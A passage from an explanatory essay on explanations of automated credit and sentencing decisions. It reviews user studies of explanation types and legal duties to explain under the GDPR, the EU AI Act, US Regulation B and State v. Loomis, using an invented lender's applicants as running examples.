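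Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether people's ratings respond to real unfairness. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, and asked 160 crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to rate its predictions on a seven-point scale. For half of the participants, the researchers processed the data to reduce racial bias. Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction of the model trained on unprocessed data.

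Participants rated the predictions for those two as less fair. The gap was larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations than with the other two styles, which described the model or the data as a whole. Only the difference between sensitivity and input influence was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the others were borderline at best. The direction is plausible, because people given a sensitivity explanation are told that a different race would have changed the prediction, while people who see only the model's weights have to work that out.

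This warning affected only people who already objected to the use of race. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. An explanation can show that a factor influenced the model, but readers still decide for themselves whether that influence is wrong.

Dodge and colleagues also found some evidence that people consider case-based explanations less fair in general, which agrees with the earlier study. However, an explanation can receive a low rating because it is informative. Their case-based explanations usually gave the share of matching past defendants whose outcome agreed with the prediction. In borderline cases this share was low, so readers who lost confidence had correctly learned that the prediction was weak.

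The sensitivity explanations in this experiment listed every change to a single feature that would have reversed the prediction. A letter of that kind would cover Ben's address as well as his income and debt. A letter giving only the nearest counterfactual would mention only his debt, so a lender that sends one can't cite the experiment in its defence.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on readable models. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices, in most cases with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups received nearly the same predictions from a linear model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth group had no model.

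Participants with a model guessed each of its predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model came closest. The test statistic implies an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations in participants' average error, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Those who could see eight weights made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no weights.

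The visible weights are a model-centric explanation because they are the same for every apartment. This kind of explanation can therefore work very well for predicting a model's output, contrary to what Edwards and Veale's general preference would suggest, but only if the model is tiny. The invented lender's formula, with three inputs and one exception, is probably about as complex as the model can be.

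A more complete explanation seems to help until it gives readers more information than they can use. Dodge and colleagues cite earlier work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, in which people formed the best mental models from explanations that were both truthful and complete. However, showing people the eight weights made things worse, even though that explanation was also truthful and complete.

With a larger model, people have to generalise from explanations of single cases. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues studied the risk that this creates an "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' term for people's tendency to believe they understand something, such as how a zip works, until they have to explain it. Forty people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them technical users, studied SHAP explanations of individual predictions and tried to understand the model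 behind them. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

The loan model shows how the illusion can arise. If the lender compares Ana with a baseline applicant who has lived at their address for five years, her address gets an attribution of zero because she has lived at hers for five years too. She could read this accurate explanation, conclude that the lender ignores addresses, and think she understood the model until someone asked her about Ben's application. Chromik's result means that a lender should test customers' understanding with new cases instead of asking them whether they understood. It doesn't show that whole-model explanations avoid the problem.

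### Noticing when the model is wrong

In two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights corrected a large error less than people who could not. The experiments tested one argument for readable models, that people who can see how a model works will notice when it fails. Participants estimated the prices of two unusual apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overvalued this apartment because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants with a model, whether or not they could see its weights, gave higher estimates for it than those without one. The test statistics imply that seeing the weights made a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which had 750 new participants and lower prices.

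Visible weights didn't help on ordinary apartments either. People who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although both groups would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

People probably missed the errors because the weights distracted them from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. A lender could cheaply copy both measures by flagging unusual applications and having loan officers record their own view before seeing the model's prediction.

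These results only partly weaken the case for readable models. Rudin's argument mainly concerns experts who spend months using a readable model to find faults and repair data. These participants were lay people who spent a short session with a model they could not change.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can lead people to over-rely on a model, which means accepting its advice even when it is wrong. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

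The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 people. Over-reliance on the AI fell when the design forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how many classification decisions people got right. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the advice, because people given explanations did 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the same kind of advice without them, based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given advice with explanations would outscore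 a random person given advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

| Type of explanation | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attribution or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Attributions rank first, but the differences between the types are not statistically significant. The true gain may also be smaller than 0.09, because Haag found a gain of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The attribution category combines attributions for single cases with importance scores for whole models, so we cannot tell from these figures whether model-centric or subject-centric explanations lead to better decisions.

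Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for the doctors and bankers who use a model's output. The pooled results don't support that advice for professionals who want to classify cases correctly, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Counterfactuals could still suit an applicant who wants to know what to change, but none of these studies measured that use.

*Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load* (Herm, 2023) compared whole-model and single-case explanations more directly, in an experiment with 271 prospective physicians. According to Haag's summary, attributions were associated with less mental effort and better classification of medical images than either overviews of the model's logic or counterfactuals. The result for overviews is consistent with Edwards and Veale's view, but counterfactuals also did worse than attributions, even though both are subject-centric.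 In an investment experiment that Haag also cites, however, attributions changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

How much an explanation helps depends partly on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies. All three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that could add to people's own judgement. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who already looks first at debt would gain little from an explanation that highlights debt, but might learn something from one that mentions the address.

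People may also need feedback on whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. With explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

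The −0.31 doesn't contradict Haag's small positive effect, because the baselines differ. An explanation can help a person use AI advice better, yet the pair can still do worse than the AI alone, as happened with the ordinary apartments. The role of feedback is less certain, because only 10 of the 74 studies included any and none varied it experimentally. Something else about those 10 studies may explain their better results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

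If they are right, lending is a difficult setting for explanations, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and gets no feedback on refusals.

### Participants with nothing at stake

Research on AI explanations seldom includes studies with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans* (2025), Ashley Suh and colleagues report that only 128 of the 18,254 papers they searched on explainable or interpretable AI had any kind of human study.

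The studies that do involve people rarely recruit those the model's predictions are about. Binns and colleagues had online participants rate decisions about invented people, though about a quarter of the participants had applied for a loan at some point. The crowd workers who judged reoffending predictions were not defendants. The participants who priced apartments or classified medical images were in the loan officer's position rather than Ben's.

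Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences and could not appeal. Having something at stake could change the results in either direction. Ben would probably read his letter more carefully than a crowd worker who earns $3 for an 18-minute survey, but he might also be much less willing to call the refusal fair.

None of the four outcomes covers what matters most to Ben, which is whether he gets a loan next time or successfully challenges the address rule. The lender could measure this by sending its 420 refused applicants different types of explanation at random, then counting how many in each group correct an error in their record, contest the decision or reapply successfully.

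## Which kinds of explanation the law requires

If the invented lender had refused Ben in Vienna, he could demand an explanation of the decision, while in Chicago the lender would have to give him its main reasons. Its letter about the same refusal could therefore be quite different in the two cities.

### The European right of access

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, deals with automated decisions in several places, three of which matter most here.

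- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
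- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and envisaged consequences.
- Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

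Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have a specific decision explained. Only the recital mentions an explanation, which is not among the three safeguards listed in Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which govern what companies disclose when they obtain someone's data, usually before they have decided anything. The phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. On this reading, the lender would have to give Ben a general account of its system but would not have to explain why it refused him.

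Edwards and Veale agreed that leaving the stronger rights to a recital caused "substantial legal uncertainty", but they found the argument about timing less convincing. People make access requests about data that a company already holds, often after a decision, so Article 15 could cover the reasons for that decision. They noted that, on either reading, the rights cover only fully automated decisions with significant effects, companies can plead trade secrets, and people often do not know that a decision about them was automated.

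### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled most of this dispute in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

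An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The company sent nothing further, and the city authority that had to enforce the ruling sided with the company. A second court then appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

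In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and its result. The court relied on Recital 71 and on the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use properly unless they understand the reasons for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had said that this right to an explanation did not exist.

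The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

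That suggestion describes a counterfactual or sensitivity-based explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in 2017. But the judges did not specify whether one variation is enough or the company has to cover every item it used, which matters a great deal when the nearest counterfactual leaves out a rule.

The words "actually applied" set a separate condition, which is closer to faithfulness than to fidelity. A surrogate that ignores addresses would not meet it, because the lender did not ignore addresses when it decided Ben's case. For the same reason, the judges required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why equal weighting had produced one result and its actual profiling another. They did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or require that CK be able to verify the explanation herself.

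The CJEU's 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA largely prevents lenders from avoiding the duty by buying a score from another firm and signing the refusals themselves. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff genuinely reconsider each case would still fall outside Article 22.

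The GDPR's text may also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a proposal to amend it was still going through the EU's legislative process, after disagreement about the proposal's content had delayed a vote.

### Who decides what stays secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit formula can easily qualify. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets against access requests, but the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

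Dun & Bradstreet had claimed this protection. Austrian law went further than the recital and generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

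The company therefore no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The applicant may still receive only a summary from an official who has read the full reasons. But the arrangement makes sense as a defence against copying, because rivals can rebuild a model from explanations sent to customers. The staff of a data protection authority can ask for the formula itself and have a legal duty of secrecy.

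### Documents for authorities, explanations for people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires both model-centric and subject-centric information, but for different readers. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 11, the developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV requires this to cover, among other things, the system's purpose, general logic, main design choices, training data, test results and accuracy for specific groups. Article 13 also requires instructions for the company that uses the system. These documents contain much the same information as model cards and datasheets, but an authority can demand them, although the people being assessed have no right to see them.

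Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people such as Ben a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, so the explanation may have to include what a loan officer did with the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for fully automated refusals, the GDPR applies instead if it provides that right.

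As of December 2026, most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The documentation duties for credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

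It is harder to say when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment did not postpone the chapter it belongs to, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the part that was postponed.

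The amended Article 111 creates a second obstacle. For high-risk systems in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to operators only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Any credit model in use in December 2026 falls under this rule. A refused applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet, although someone could argue that the right already exists because the article's own date did not change.

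### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is older and less demanding. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or tell applicants that their score was too low.

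The official interpretations of Regulation B add that a lender must give reasons it actually considered or scored, and may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car was one of these reasons, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so the disclosure resembles a feature attribution without the numbers.

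The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders not to use complex models if this meant they could not give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders cannot rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons are not the real ones.

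The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. It said many of its documents had gone beyond the law, but identified no error in either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

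The act and the regulation still require specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. The withdrawal mainly makes the bureau less likely to act against a lender that gives inadequate reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued a new circular to the same effect in May 2026, but the description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number and date may be wrong.

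PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The same month, the group Better Markets criticised the federal bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring the fair-lending risks of refusals without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

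Colorado will go further than federal law in one respect. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This will help people whose records contain errors, but a list of data does not show which items affected the decision.

### Sentencing and judge-made rules

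US credit applicants can rely on a statute when seeking an explanation, but Eric Loomis had to rely on the constitutional right to due process. A Wisconsin judge had seen his COMPAS risk score before sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its developer kept the weights secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records behind his score and that his sentence did not depend on the score alone. The court allowed continued use of COMPAS if reports containing the scores carry written warnings. One warning is that the developer has not disclosed how it weights the factors, and another is that some studies have raised questions about disproportionately high scores for minority offenders.

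The warnings are model-centric and mostly list reasons for caution. Nobody had to explain Loomis's score to him. He could have spotted a wrong entry in his record, but he couldn't have learned how much his age or past offences had affected the score. The Wisconsin judges also let the developer keep the weights secret without inspecting them, whereas the CJEU now requires a court or authority to examine what a company wants to withhold.

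Deeks thinks judges should demand more than this and decide case by case what to demand, creating a "common law of xAI". A judge handles a real dispute with a particular audience, so the rules can differ for a jury, a defendant and a government agency. Deeks also objects that private developers have so far largely decided what counts as an explanation, and expects court rulings to show them what to build. At sentencing, judges have their own motives for asking for explanations, because they have to give reasons, want to avoid reversal on appeal and must ensure due process.

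Deeks matches the kind of explanation a government agency should give to the kind of decision it makes. Suppose an environmental agency uses a model to set a national limit on a chemical. The limit applies to everybody, so a court reviewing it needs a model-centric explanation of the data, assumptions and tests behind the model. If another agency uses a model to reject one person's claim for disability benefits, the court needs a subject-centric explanation of that case. Deeks expects agencies to prepare such explanations routinely once they know judges will ask for them.

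The division is sensible, but a court hearing an individual claim may need both kinds of explanation. A claimant who suspects that a model works badly for people with a rare illness cannot show this from one case and would need error rates for the group. An agency's rule may also look reasonable on average but fail in cases that only individual explanations would reveal.

The judges in Loomis had every motive that Deeks lists and still asked for very little, which makes the case a difficult precedent for Deeks. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. CK's case is more encouraging. A local court appointed an expert, the expert proposed a detailed list, and a higher court replaced it with a standard that can be applied to other cases. But the higher court was interpreting a statute that already required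 "meaningful information", and the court in Loomis had no such statute.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale doubt that rights to an explanation do much good. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people who receive information can use it to protect themselves, when most lack the time, money and expertise to do so. They compare the likely result to privacy notices, which people accept without reading. They add that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically do harm through the way they classify groups.

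Edwards and Veale would rather improve systems before anyone uses them and give outside bodies the power to examine a system as a whole. The GDPR already provides some of the means. A company planning to make significant automated decisions about people must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, assesses the risks and sets out how the company will reduce them. Certification schemes can add an outside check. Edwards and Veale also want regulators and civil society organisations to review models for accuracy and bias, instead of only helping individuals to challenge decisions.

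For the address rule, this criticism is largely right. An auditor with access to the model could find that the rule causes 20 of every 100 recent movers to be refused a loan, which Ben could not discover from his own case. But an impact assessment has the same weakness as a model card, because the company writes it, and the GDPR does not require the company to publish it. The AI Act will also require lenders to assess how credit systems affect fundamental rights, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027.

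Deeks replies that Edwards and Veale overlook judges, who can use explanations that an ordinary applicant cannot. Courts can also keep the requirements feasible and suited to the people involved. This answers the objection about expertise but not the one about time and money, because judges see only the cases people bring. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 ruling in 2025, over a contract worth €10 a month. Few people would persist that long, though her persistence did change the law across the EU.

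A duty to explain may also deter discrimination when nobody reads the explanation. The CFPB cited US courts that have said lenders will be discouraged from discriminating if they know they must explain their refusals. This effect depends on a duty strict enough that a lender cannot satisfy it with a harmless-sounding reason, and on some risk of being caught.

The American experience since 2025 also counts against relying mainly on oversight bodies. A regulator can withdraw guidance and cut back enforcement within months of a change of government. ECOA's requirement to give reasons has outlasted that change because it is in a statute, and refused applicants can sue under it themselves. Individual rights and public oversight therefore seem to work better together. An audit can measure a rule's effect on a group, and a complaint from someone like Ben can give the auditor a reason to investigate.

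### What Ben would find out

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | What Ben would learn about the address rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | yes | that the lender used his time at the address, and probably that it counted against him |
| AI Act, technical documentation | no, from December 2027 | nothing, because it goes to the authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | doubtful | probably that it was a main element of the decision |
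| ECOA and Regulation B | yes | that it was a principal reason, but not how the rule works |
| Colorado's AI law | no, from January 2027 | that his time at the address was among the data |

In Vienna, the lender decides without human involvement, so Article 15(1)(h) applies. The lender's formula is simple enough that the CJEU's objection to complex formulas hardly matters. The lender could tell Ben that it compares his income, minus twice his debt, with a threshold that is higher for people who moved within the last two years. If the lender claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority could let Ben see the part about recent moves but not the weight on debt.

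The lender might instead rely on the CJEU's remark about varying the data and tell Ben only that a debt of 10 would have been enough. It would still have to disclose that it had used his time at the address, but he would not learn that this had decided his case. A national court should probably reject such a letter, because the right exists to let people contest decisions.

In Chicago, the answer depends on how the lender selects its principal reasons. The official interpretations don't require a particular method, but they describe two acceptable ones. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 55 and a debt of 15, and the average threshold is 21. Compared with these averages, the applicants' margins break down as follows.

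| | Income | Debt | Address | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | −5 | +6 | −9 | −8 |
| Ana | −15 | 0 | +1 | −14 |

Ben's notice would name his time at the address first and his income second. It would not mention his debt, which counted in his favour, whereas a nearest-counterfactual letter would mention only debt. The lender could give the first reason by ticking "length of residence" on the CFPB's sample form. The notice would not tell Ben about the two-year mark, so he would not know that waiting one more year would be enough.

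Ana's notice would mention only her income, so she would not learn from it that moving for a better-paid job could count against her. In Vienna she would at least know that the lender considers how long people have lived at their address.

Knowing about the rule does not make it unlawful. ECOA prohibits discrimination by characteristics such as race, national origin and age, but does not mention recent moves. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, a neutral rule could still count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group much more than others and the lender could not justify it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a lawsuit against the change on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts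 association of community developers. While the change stands, a lender whose applicants who moved recently are mostly immigrants can truthfully give each of them "length of residence" as a reason, and the pattern alone no longer counts as discrimination under Regulation B.
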